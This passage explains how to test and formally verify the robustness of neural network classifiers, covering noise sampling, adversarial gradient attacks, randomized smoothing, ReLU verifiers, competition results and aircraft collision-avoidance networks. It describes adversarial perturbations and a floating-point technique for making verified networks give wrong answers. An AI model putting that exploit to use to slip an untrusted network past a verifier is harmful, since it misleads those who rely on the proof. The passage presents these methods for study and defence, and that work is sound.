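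The attack may overstate the distance because it follows a single direction, and Sutton and colleagues state that the resulting ε is only an upper bound. For a few images ε is certainly too large, because noise no longer than ε changed their classification. A moderate error would matter a great deal for noise of length 10ε, which would cross a flat boundary about once in 2,000 samples if the true distance were 0.59ε. At 5ε the same rate requires a true distance of 0.30ε, so the attack would have to overstate the distance by a factor of more than three. The gradient paths that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed were off by far less on average, though in a different and much smaller network.

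A slight curve in the boundary would have a similar effect. Suppose the boundary bends around the image like the inside of a large sphere of radius R. Noise of length δ then crosses when its component towards the boundary exceeds roughly ε − δ²/(2R), instead of ε. At δ = 10ε, a radius of 120ε is enough to produce one crossing in 2,000 samples, and at about 50ε half of all samples cross. Such a boundary would look almost flat near the image. The effect depends on the average bend over all directions, so the boundary could also curve more strongly in a few directions and be flat in the rest.

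The differences between pairs of classes are evidence that the boundaries are not flat. With a flat boundary, the share of images flipped by noise depends only on the ratio δ/ε. But noise of 10ε flipped the fewest images in pairs where ε was small. It flipped 7 per cent for birds and cats, where the average ε was 0.37, and 44 per cent for horses and ships, where it was 1.41. Dogs and frogs are an exception, with a fairly small average ε of 0.77 and a rate of 43 per cent.

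Some of this noise is also far too strong to count as a small change. The noise on the cat picture had length 19.4 and changed individual colour values by more than the whole range from black to white. The researchers did not cut the resulting values back to the valid range before passing them to the network. A wrong label under such noise may be unrelated to the boundary 1.94 away along the gradient.

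Sutton and colleagues do not try to match the measured rates to the flat-boundary bound. They find it unsurprising that the rates rise with noise strength, and they regard the experiments as confirming the theory. That is fair for the direction of the effect but not for its size. They suggest that ImageNet's rates may be lower because it has more inputs. Their theorem for uneven boundaries includes an exponentially small term, but this helps only if the boundary's slope, relative to a plane, is below roughly ε/δ. When δ is ten times ε, the slope must be below about 0.1, so the guarantee weakens as the noise grows.

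The practical conclusion still holds despite these doubts, because noise that stays close to the image rarely reveals the instability. At twice the attack's length, 2,000 samples failed to reveal it in more than 99 per cent of the vulnerable images in every collection.

Training on noisy images was not a good remedy either. When Sutton and colleagues added noise of up to 0.5 to every colour value during training, test accuracy on birds and cats fell from 85.2 to 81.5 per cent, and the share of images open to attack rose from 90 to 98 per cent. On aeroplanes and cars, that share fell from 87 to 74 per cent, but accuracy also fell, from 96.5 to 89.5 per cent. The average attack did become longer for birds and cats. Sutton and colleagues warn that this could be partly a selection effect, because the less accurate network may misclassify the images nearest the boundary, which then drop out of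 the average.

### When noise does find the fault

Sutton and colleagues also give a counterexample in which random noise reveals instability in any number of dimensions. A ball of radius 1 is cut in half, each half is its own class, and the classifier's boundary is the cut. The classifier makes no mistakes, but when the dimension n is high, most points lie about 1/√n from the cut. Random noise of length δ typically moves a point towards or away from the cut by about δ/√n, so the ratio of the two distances doesn't shrink as n grows. A direct calculation shows that the chance of a changed answer approaches arctan(δ)/π. For noise of length 0.1 that is 3.2 per cent, which a few dozen samples would reveal.

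If we pull the two halves apart by a fixed gap of 2ε, every point is at least ε from the boundary, and the chance that random noise crosses it again falls exponentially with n. Sutton and colleagues conclude that this margin between the data and the boundary hides the instability from random tests. The margin is an improvement because no change shorter than ε can cross the boundary, but it also makes random noise unlikely to find the longer changes that can.

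Random testing can miss almost all unstable inputs. In the two-class model mentioned earlier, the classes fill overlapping balls of radius 1 whose centres lie 0.05 on either side of a flat boundary. When each point has 150,528 coordinates, practically every point is within 0.1 of the boundary, so a change of that length can flip its answer. Yet random noise of length 2.5 changes the answer at most about twice in ten million trials.

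A classifier can be accurate on ordinary images without being robust to noise. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) construct such a classifier from two networks. The first, a ResNet, labels 92.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 87.3 per cent after random noise of up to 8/255 is added to each colour value. The second, PixelCNN, estimates how probable an image is under the training data. The new classifier uses the ResNet's label for probable images and a random label for improbable ones.

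Only 175 of the 10,000 test images fall below the chosen threshold, compared with 9,874 of the noisy ones. Song and colleagues used the separate rates to calculate an expected accuracy of about 90.6 per cent on clean images and 11.0 per cent on noisy ones. They did not run the combined classifier. The construction is artificial, but it shows why a noise test is worth running. A single noisy copy of each image would expose a weakness that the ordinary test set misses.

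### What a run of clean tests proves

Sampling gives sound conclusions about how often something happens. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that N independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^N, which is below 5 per cent once p is larger than about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 2,000 clean tests, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.15 per cent.

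The rule does not depend on the number of inputs or the network's design. Random points can also measure the size of a decision region. With 1,000 points, an estimate of the "accept" share in the two-neuron network has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The error would be no larger for a region with the same share in 3,072 dimensions.

The conclusion applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Testing 2,000 noisy copies of one photograph does not give a failure rate for other photographs. Sutton and colleagues also reused the same 2,000 random directions for every image in a collection, so results for different images are not fully independent.

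Two meanings of stability are easy to confuse in a noise test. A classifier is ε-stable at x if f(x + s) = f(x) for every change s of length at most ε. It is ε-stable at x with confidence υ if a change drawn from a stated distribution leaves the answer the same with probability at least υ. The second property, statistical robustness, is the right one for a camera whose sensor adds random noise. 2,000 random tests that leave the answer unchanged are good evidence for it at υ = 0.9985, but it is irrelevant when an attacker can choose s.

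Plain sampling is an inefficient way to measure very small failure rates. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, a tester needs about 30 million samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Webb and colleagues, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting, which needs fewer samples. It starts with ordinary random samples and keeps those with the smallest margins, say the lowest tenth. It copies these and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes the margin back above the level already reached. It repeats the selection and copying until the margin reaches zero.

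Each round multiplies the estimated probability by a tenth, so a rate of 10⁻⁷ takes about seven rounds and a rate of 3 × 10⁻²⁸ takes about 28. The method relies on the margin falling steadily as inputs approach a failure. If the only failures lie in a small pocket surrounded by large margins, all the copies may move elsewhere, and the estimate will then be far too low.

A measured error rate under noise can also reveal something about distance. If normally distributed noise of size σ per coordinate produces errors at a rate μ, and the boundary is flat, then the boundary lies at a distance of

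σ·|Φ⁻¹(μ)|,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An error rate of 1 per cent puts it at 2.33σ. Ford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this relation to argue that errors under noise and adversarial perturbations are two signs of the same fault. There is a guarantee for other boundaries too, but it concerns the noisy inputs and not the original one. Whatever shape the errors form, at least half of the noisy inputs lie within that distance of an error.

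This doesn't contradict Sutton and colleagues. Errors under noise do show that a boundary is near, but finding none in a few thousand samples shows only that a flat boundary is probably more than about three times σ away, which may still be a tiny distance. Cutting the error rate under noise from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent is a large gain by ordinary standards, but it moves a flat boundary only from 2.33σ to 3.09σ away.

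### Certifying a different classifier

Sampling can support a guarantee against chosen perturbations if we change the classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) replace a network f with a smoothed classifier g. To label x, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer.

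Suppose f gives answer A on a share p of all possible noisy copies of x, with p above one half. Then g keeps the answer A for every change to x that is shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The inputs on which f does not answer A make up a share 1 − p of the noise around x. In the worst case, they fill everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the direction in which x moves, because this makes the share grow fastest. The boundary must then lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, and the share reaches one half only when x reaches the boundary. With any other arrangement of these inputs, x can move at least as far before the share reaches one half.

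Nobody knows p exactly, so the method uses a lower limit estimated from samples. If all N samples give answer A, p is above 1 − 3/N with 95 per cent confidence (the rule of three). The certified radius is about 3.0σ for 2,000 samples, 4.0σ for 100,000 and 5.0σ for 10 million. To certify a much larger radius, a tester has to increase σ, and f must then give the right answer under stronger noise. With 100,000 samples, a radius of 0.5 requires σ to be at least 0.125, or about 32 of the 255 colour steps.

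Sutton and colleagues criticise methods of this kind because they may need exponentially many samples to find even one that changes the answer. This is a good objection to using noise to detect instability in f, but a weaker one to smoothing, which guarantees nothing about f and does not need to find a failure. A narrow pocket of wrong answers close to x can make f unstable there while g is provably stable, because the pocket contains too little of the noise to change the majority. The objection also explains why the radius grows so slowly with the number of samples.

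The guarantee requires many runs of f for every answer from g. There is also a small, stated chance that the sampling gives a wrong estimate of p and the certificate is wrong.

### Searching instead of sampling

The methods differ in the question they answer, so a good result from one can't stand in for another.

| Test | Question | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Collected test inputs | How often is the network wrong on inputs like these? | An upper limit on that error rate |
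| Noise around one input | How often does this noise change the answer? | An upper limit on that share |
| Gradient search | Can this search find a failure within the permitted distance? | No guarantee about inputs that the search did not try |
| Randomized smoothing | How far can the input move before the smoothed answer might change? | A radius for the smoothed classifier, with stated confidence |

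Gradient search is by far the best of these at finding failures. In the experiments on ResNet50, moving along one gradient direction changed the classification of 94.2 per cent of images, while 2,000 random perturbations of up to five times the length changed almost none. In Sutton and colleagues' two-ball model, the gradient points exactly along the shortest route to the boundary. With 3,072 input dimensions in this model, a perturbation that moves one point 0.1 past the boundary has at least a 96 per cent chance of also changing the classification of another random point of the same class.

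A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. On the network that separates frogs from ships, the attack failed on 30 per cent of the correctly labelled test images. Because the network classifies some inputs as frogs and others as ships, there is a boundary at some distance from each of these images, but the failed search does not show how far away it is. Where the gradient is zero, as at (−0.5, 0) in the two-neuron network, a gradient search never leaves its starting point.

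Some defences make the gradient less useful without necessarily moving the boundary. Song and colleagues propose one that alters each image slightly to make it more probable before classifying it. They report that accuracy under the strongest attack they tried on CIFAR-10 rose from 32 to 70 per cent, and that the altering step makes gradient-based attacks especially difficult. Testers who use these attacks to look for unstable inputs face the same difficulty. Like every robust accuracy measured by attack, the 70 per cent is only an upper limit. Showing that no permitted perturbation would change an image's classification requires a proof that covers every input in the neighbourhood.

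## Proving that one neighbourhood is stable

Local robustness verification tries to prove that every input in a neighbourhood X receives an output in a set Y of acceptable ones, rather than searching for an input that fails. For a classifier that should give answer i, this means showing that the margin yᵢ(x) − yⱼ(x) is positive for every j ≠ i and every x in X. The proof applies to the network itself, unlike a certificate from randomized smoothing.

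In the two-neuron network, let X be the box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.4, −0.4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.4. The network rejects every input in this box, because the score never exceeds 0.8 there and acceptance requires a score of 1. This is easy to check from the table of the network's four linear pieces, but a larger network has far too many pieces to list.

### One binary choice per neuron

Once we fix an activation pattern, searching X for an input that gets the wrong answer is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. But a network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

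*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can always find one or rule one out in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Verifying ReLU networks is hard because they can encode logic problems. For an input x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero restricts x to 0 (false) or 1 (true). A single neuron, ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), can then check the condition "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", giving 0 if it holds and 1 if it fails. A network that adds up these expressions for every variable and condition can output zero only if some assignment of true and false meets all the conditions. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the standard NP-complete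 problem, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve that problem quickly.

Particular networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, starts by ignoring the ReLU conditions and solving only the linear part of the problem. It then repairs the neurons whose outputs don't equal max(0, z), and splits a neuron into its two cases, on and off, only when repair isn't enough. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that bounds found along the way often show that a neuron can only be on, or only off, which removes many splits.

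Katz and colleagues used Reluplex on 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for instance, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

### Replacing a neuron with two lines

Most current verifiers first try to avoid the binary choices. Suppose we know that a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u for every input in X. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. Otherwise it is undecided. (Verification papers call such a neuron "unstable", which is a different matter from instability of the output.)

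A linear relaxation replaces each undecided neuron with a line below it and a line above it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The graph bends upwards between these points, so it never rises above the line. The gap is widest at z = 0, where it equals u|l|/(u − l).

To bound a margin from below, a verifier starts at the output and works backwards:

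1. The margin is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. Replace each undecided neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive, and with its upper line if its weight is negative.
2. The result is linear in that layer's sums z. Each z is a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier, so substitute those and repeat the first step.
3. When only the inputs remain, the bound has the form c·x + d. Over all inputs within an ℓ∞ distance ε of x₀, its smallest value is c·x₀ + d − ε‖c‖₁. If this is positive for every rival class, the answer cannot change.

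The verifier computes the ranges [l, u] by applying the same procedure to each layer in turn. A loose range in an early layer makes the later ranges looser, so the error tends to grow with depth and with the size of X.

In the example, both sums, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, range from −0.4 to 0.8. Proving "reject" requires an upper bound on the score, so both neurons take their upper line, ⅔(z + 0.4). Adding the two gives

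s ≤ ⅔(x₁ + x₂ + 0.4) + ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.4) = (4/3)x₁ + 0.53,

which reaches about 1.07 at x₁ = 0.4. The bound is correct but too loose to prove that the score stays below 1. It is still much better than treating the neurons separately. Each neuron can reach 0.8, which would give a limit of 1.6, but they can't both do so at once. The backward calculation accounts for this because the x₂ terms cancel.

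The lower lines are valid for any α from 0 to 1, but the best value depends on the rest of the network. α-CROWN, a widely used version of the method, adjusts the α values by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. The example uses only upper lines, so adjusting α wouldn't tighten its bound. The same linear bounds can also enclose a preimage.

### Splitting when the bound is too loose

Branch and bound restores the binary choices only where they are needed. It picks an undecided neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and computes a new bound for each.

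Splitting the first neuron of the example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), gives two cases. If it is off, the score is just the second neuron, which is at most 0.8, so this case is finished. If it is on, the bound becomes

x₁ + x₂ + ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.4),

which still reaches 1.07, at the corner (0.4, 0.4). We therefore have to split the second neuron as well. If both neurons are on, the score is 2x₁, and if only the first is on, it is x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 0.8 in the box. These three cases cover all of X, so the network provably rejects every input in it.

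A decided neuron also limits which inputs belong to a case, and β-CROWN uses this limit to tighten the bound. In the case z ≥ 0, we can add βz to an upper bound for any β ≥ 0, and the bound stays valid because βz is never negative for inputs in the case. For other inputs in X, z is negative, so a positive β lowers the bound, which can reduce its maximum over X.

Some verifiers split the inputs instead. Cutting the box at x₂ = 0 lowers the bound to exactly 1, which doesn't complete the proof because a tie counts as "accept". Cutting each half again at x₁ = 0.2 lowers the bound to 0.93 and completes the proof with four boxes. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, but for an image of 3,072 values, halving every side once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

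A verifier that keeps splitting is called complete because, with enough time and exact arithmetic, it will either prove the property or find a counterexample. A verifier that computes bounds without splitting is faster but incomplete, since it may return "unknown".

### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition compares these tools on standard hardware, with a time limit for each question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The table compares the winner, a complete verifier called α,β-CROWN, with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack and then computes bounds without splitting.

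| Networks | Size | Time limit per question | α,β-CROWN solved | SuperSimple solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLU neurons, 5 inputs | 116 seconds | 100% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 80% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million parameters | 100 seconds | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers, radius 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 100 seconds | 61.5% | 0% |
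| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million parameters | 20 minutes on average | 100% | 0% |

("Solved" means either a proof or a valid counterexample.)

The ACAS Xu row shows how much the methods have improved. These questions originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now answer all 186 within the limit, and α,β-CROWN needs about two seconds for many of them. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors, which can compute many bounds at once.

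A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The number of undecided neurons usually matters more than the total number of neurons. VGG-16 is about two thousand times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about it. Some of those questions allow changes to only one pixel, though others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

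The way a network is written also affects how hard the proof is. For any number t, t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so we can replace a neuron that is always on with two undecided ones without changing any output. The Relusplitter benchmark contains networks rewritten in a broadly similar way to have more undecided neurons. SuperSimple solved 43.3 per cent of its questions, while α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

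On CIFAR-100, both tools found 33 counterexamples among 200 questions, but the complete verifier also produced 127 proofs, while SuperSimple produced none. This comparison exaggerates the difference on ordinary test images, because the benchmark's creators had removed every image that a basic bound could verify. The same team developed α,β-CROWN and had used the same kind of bound to train the networks, which tends to make networks easier to verify.

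A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, compared with the winner's 123. This result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark contains few or no images with counterexamples, so a faulty verifier that called everything stable could also get full marks. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

### Robust accuracy with a proof

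An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, but a verifier can also give a lower limit. For another benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with certified training, which is designed to produce networks that verifiers can prove stable. He ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network and radius | Clean accuracy | Proved stable and correct | Not settled in time |
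|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At 8/255, the true robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network must lie between 35.5 and 36.8 per cent. The range is narrow, but the accuracy is low. The best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's survey was far more accurate, both without an attack and under attack at the same radius, but its robust accuracy has not been proved. Choosing the network with a guarantee currently means giving up a lot of accuracy.

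The true robust accuracy of the wider network at 2/255 could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent, so the extra width may have made the network more stable, less stable or neither. Kaulen then selected 60 questions from the six networks for the competition, including 36 that had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. The best tool solved 63.3 per cent of the 60.

### Boxes around sentences

Verifiers can also examine text classifiers if the text has been converted into numbers. The safeNLP benchmark uses two small networks, one that detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that detects medical queries. For each sentence, the benchmark uses a language model to turn many variants into lists of 30 numbers, then defines the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

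α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 questions, proving 418 boxes stable and finding counterexamples in 662. The second figure does not mean that 61 per cent of the sentences have a rewording that fools the classifier, because most points in a box correspond to no actual sentence. The proofs have a limit as well. They cover rewordings whose numbers fall inside the box, but a new paraphrase might fall outside it.

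### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

These proofs usually treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every calculation. The order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum, so two programs that run the same network can give slightly different scores.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a "proved" answer wrong. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. They took an image that the verifier had declared stable and dimmed it until it only just passed verification. They then found the permitted perturbation that brought the margin closest to zero, and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel. For some images, rounding errors changed the predicted class.

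They tried 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five ways of running the network, and succeeded in 16 of 160 cases on MNIST and 66 of 160 on CIFAR-10. Of these 82 successes, 32 came from one fast method of computing image filters, which rounds more coarsely than the others.

Jia and Rinard looked for images at the very edge of what the verifier would accept, so their success rate does not estimate how often ordinary proofs fail. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, is looser and so leaves some margin for error. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could still defeat it with a network designed for the purpose. One neuron in this network never turns on in exact arithmetic, but rounding can turn it on and change the network's answer. This matters if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from someone it does not trust.

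A simple precaution is to verify a slightly larger radius than the one claimed. Jia and Rinard warn that no fixed allowance is a guarantee, because a network can magnify a rounding error by any amount. They discuss three stronger remedies:

- Exact arithmetic removes the error from the proof, but it is slow, and the deployed network would have to use exact arithmetic too.
- Conservative rounding makes every bound in the proof slightly wider, enough to include the possible error. The result is valid only for the ways of running the network that the analysis covers.
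- Quantised networks restrict weights and neuron values to coarse steps, so that small errors disappear when the result is rounded to the nearest step.

Some tools have adopted the second remedy. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. The third remedy can make verification harder. The competition included traffic-sign networks whose weights were all +1 or −1, and no tool proved stability for any of the 45 questions about them. The best tool found counterexamples for 36.

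The competition has also tightened its rules for counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not penalise another tool's proof because of it.

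Programming errors are a separate risk. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer on the main benchmarks. The winner gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and a tool called Agate gave 955 after a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Disagreement between tools exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues therefore aim, in the longer term, to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

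### What a yes or no leaves out

A "yes" applies to only one neighbourhood of one chosen input, so checking many inputs takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen's experiment took 60,000 runs for six networks, and the 2,994 that reached the time limit would alone take about 35 days on one machine. Even if all 10,000 neighbourhoods around the CIFAR-10 test images were proved stable at 8/255, they would fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of the space of possible images. Most of that space is noise that no camera would produce, but almost all the photographs a deployed network will receive are also outside those neighbourhoods.

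A "no" usually comes with one counterexample, which does not show how common such inputs are or where the others lie. Suppose we extend the example box to x₁ = 0.5 and keep the same range for x₂. The answer becomes "no" because the inputs on the right-hand edge score exactly 1 and the network accepts them. These inputs form a line with no area, so a random input from the box would almost never be one of them. If we extend the box to x₁ = 1, the network accepts half of it. The answer is still "no", although an engineer would want to treat this case very differently from the first.

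## Computing an exact preimage

Each version of the example box in the previous section needed its own proof or counterexample. With a complete description of the "accept" region, we could settle every version by comparing its box with that region. Such a description always exists for a ReLU network and an output set with flat sides, because the preimage consists of finitely many flat-sided pieces. Matoba and Fleuret find these pieces by working backwards from the output one layer at a time.

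### Inverting one layer at a time

The algorithm describes every set by linear inequalities Ay ≤ b, with one inequality for each row of the matrix A and the vector b. For a classifier, the scores that produce answer i are those that satisfy yⱼ − yᵢ ≤ 0 for every other class j.

Suppose the network applies a layer f₁ and then a layer f₂. The output f₂(f₁(x)) lies in Y exactly when f₁(x) lies in f₂⁻¹(Y), so

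(f₂ ∘ f₁)⁻¹(Y) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(Y)).

The algorithm can therefore invert the last layer, then the one before it, and so on back to the input. If a set has several pieces, it can invert them separately, because the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages:

f⁻¹(S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_N) = f⁻¹(S₁) ∪ … ∪ f⁻¹(S_N).

A linear layer computes Wx + a. Substituting this for y in Ay ≤ b gives the preimage

{ x : AWx ≤ b − Aa }.

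The number of inequalities stays the same, and the substitution works even if the matrix W has no inverse.

A ReLU layer is linear once we know which neurons are on. Let ν be an activation pattern, with νᵢ = 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off, and let D_ν be the diagonal matrix with these values on its diagonal. For sums z that match the pattern, ReLU(z) = D_ν z. The preimage of { y : Ay ≤ b } is therefore the union, over all patterns ν, of the sets

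{ z : A D_ν z ≤ b, with zᵢ ≥ 0 where νᵢ = 1 and zᵢ ≤ 0 where νᵢ = 0 }.

A layer with n neurons can split one set into as many as 2ⁿ, and the next ReLU layer can split each of those again. Some of the sets are unbounded, because a neuron that is off outputs zero however negative its sum is. Intersecting them with the box of permitted inputs turns them into bounded polytopes.

### The example network

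The two-neuron network accepts an input when its score s is at least 1. Inverting the output layer turns s ≥ 1 into the condition ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≥ 1, where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Inverting the ReLU layer splits this condition into one case for each activation pattern, and substituting for z₁ and z₂ turns each case into conditions on x₁ and x₂.

| Neurons that are on | Condition on the sums | Condition on the inputs | Area in the square |
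|---|---|---|---|
| Both | z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0, z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ ≥ \|x₂\|, x₁ ≥ 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First only | z₁ ≥ 1, z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ x₁ | 0.25 |
| Second only | z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1, −x₂ ≥ x₁ | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 ≥ 1 | Impossible | 0 |

The "accept" region is the union of three polytopes: a four-sided one on the right, a triangle at the top and another at the bottom. They touch only along their edges, so their areas add up to the 1.25 given earlier, or 31.25 per cent of the square.

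These polytopes are enough to answer all the earlier questions about boxes. The network accepts some input in a box exactly when the box intersects at least one of the three polytopes, and the area of the overlap measures how much of the box it accepts.

### Other kinds of layer

Many networks contain more than linear and ReLU layers, but Matoba and Fleuret show how to rewrite the common types:

- A convolution computes weighted sums of small patches of an image, using the same weights for every patch. It is a linear layer whose matrix is mostly zeros.
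- Max-pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. For two values, max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q), and repeating this step handles larger groups. Each step adds a ReLU, so it can also add patterns.
- Batch normalisation rescales values by fixed amounts once training is over, so the linear layers can absorb it.
- Dropout switches neurons off at random during training but does nothing afterwards, so the algorithm ignores it.

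A residual block computes x + W₂ReLU(W₁x). Because x appears in both terms, the algorithm has to invert the block as a whole. For a fixed pattern ν, the block is the linear map (I + W₂D_νW₁)x, where I is the identity matrix, so the preimage is again a union over patterns.

Softmax is harder to rewrite because it is not piecewise linear. It does not change which class scores highest, so the algorithm can leave it out when computing a decision region. But with three or more classes, the set of scores that give one class a probability of at least 0.9 has a curved boundary, which linear inequalities can't describe exactly.

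### Advice that keeps pilots apart

Matoba and Fleuret's main application is aircraft collision avoidance. The ACAS X family of systems takes its advice from a large table of scores, which is difficult to store on certified aircraft hardware. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) cites earlier work in which a neural network reduced the storage by a factor of 1,000.

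The real systems were not fully public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built an open-source imitation, HorizontalCAS. Forty networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, replace its table of 21.8 million encounter states. The previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. Matoba and Fleuret trained their own networks on data from this system. These networks take three inputs: the horizontal distances to the other aircraft, x and y, and the angle ψ between the two aircraft's headings.

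The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" leaves the pilot free to turn at up to 1.5 degrees per second either way. "Weak left" and "weak right" require a turn of 1 to 2 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" require 2 to 4.

Matoba and Fleuret point out an example of instability in one of Julian and Kochenderfer's networks. The network agrees closely with the table overall, but it has small islands of "strong right" inside a region of "weak right", and the table has no such islands. As the danger steadily lessened, a pilot could receive a strong advisory, then a weak one, then a strong one again.

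Another of their examples wrongly says that Katz and colleagues found that a network need not advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues proved that the network they tested does give this advice throughout the region they specified, as Julian and Kochenderfer correctly report. Katz and colleagues found a wrong advisory in a different test, in which the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The network should then have advised "clear of conflict" or "weak left", but Reluplex found an input for which it gave a different advisory.

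### Following an encounter over time

Two aircraft might come too close after a series of advisories, even if each one looks sensible. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore compute which encounter states the aircraft can reach when the pilot follows the network's advice. Let Ψ(i, S) be the set of states reachable in one step from any state in S when the advisory is i. This set accounts for every turn the advisory permits and every turn the other aircraft might make, up to a stated limit.

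In Matoba and Fleuret's summary, the method works on a grid:

1. Divide the space of encounters into cells, and mark those in which an encounter can begin, with the other aircraft at its greatest distance.
2. For each marked cell, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network gives anywhere in the cell.
3. For each of these advisories, mark every cell that the encounter could enter in the next step.
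4. Repeat from the newly marked cells until the set stops changing, it includes an unsafe state, or the time limit for the encounter runs out.

If the set includes no unsafe state at any point before the encounter ends, the system is safe under the stated assumptions about how aircraft move. If it does include one, the danger may be real or may come from the grid, because when a decision boundary runs through a cell, the method has to assume that every state in the cell could receive either advisory, even states that receive only one.

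Matoba and Fleuret measured how common such cells are by dividing each of the three inputs into g equal parts and comparing the network's advice at the eight corners of every cell. The cell counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Divisions per axis, g | Cells, g³ | Share with different advice at the corners | Number of such cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64,000 | 5.13% | 3,300 |
| 80 | 512,000 | 2.53% | 13,000 |
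| 120 | 1,728,000 | 1.68% | 29,000 |
| 160 | 4,096,000 | 1.27% | 52,000 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 1.01% | 80,000 |

The share is very close to 2/g in every row. A boundary between regions is a surface, so the number of cells it passes through is proportional to g², out of g³ cells. Halving the share therefore requires eight times as many cells, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent would require about 8 billion. These shares are also lower limits, because a cell can contain an island of different advice even when all eight of its corners have the same advice.

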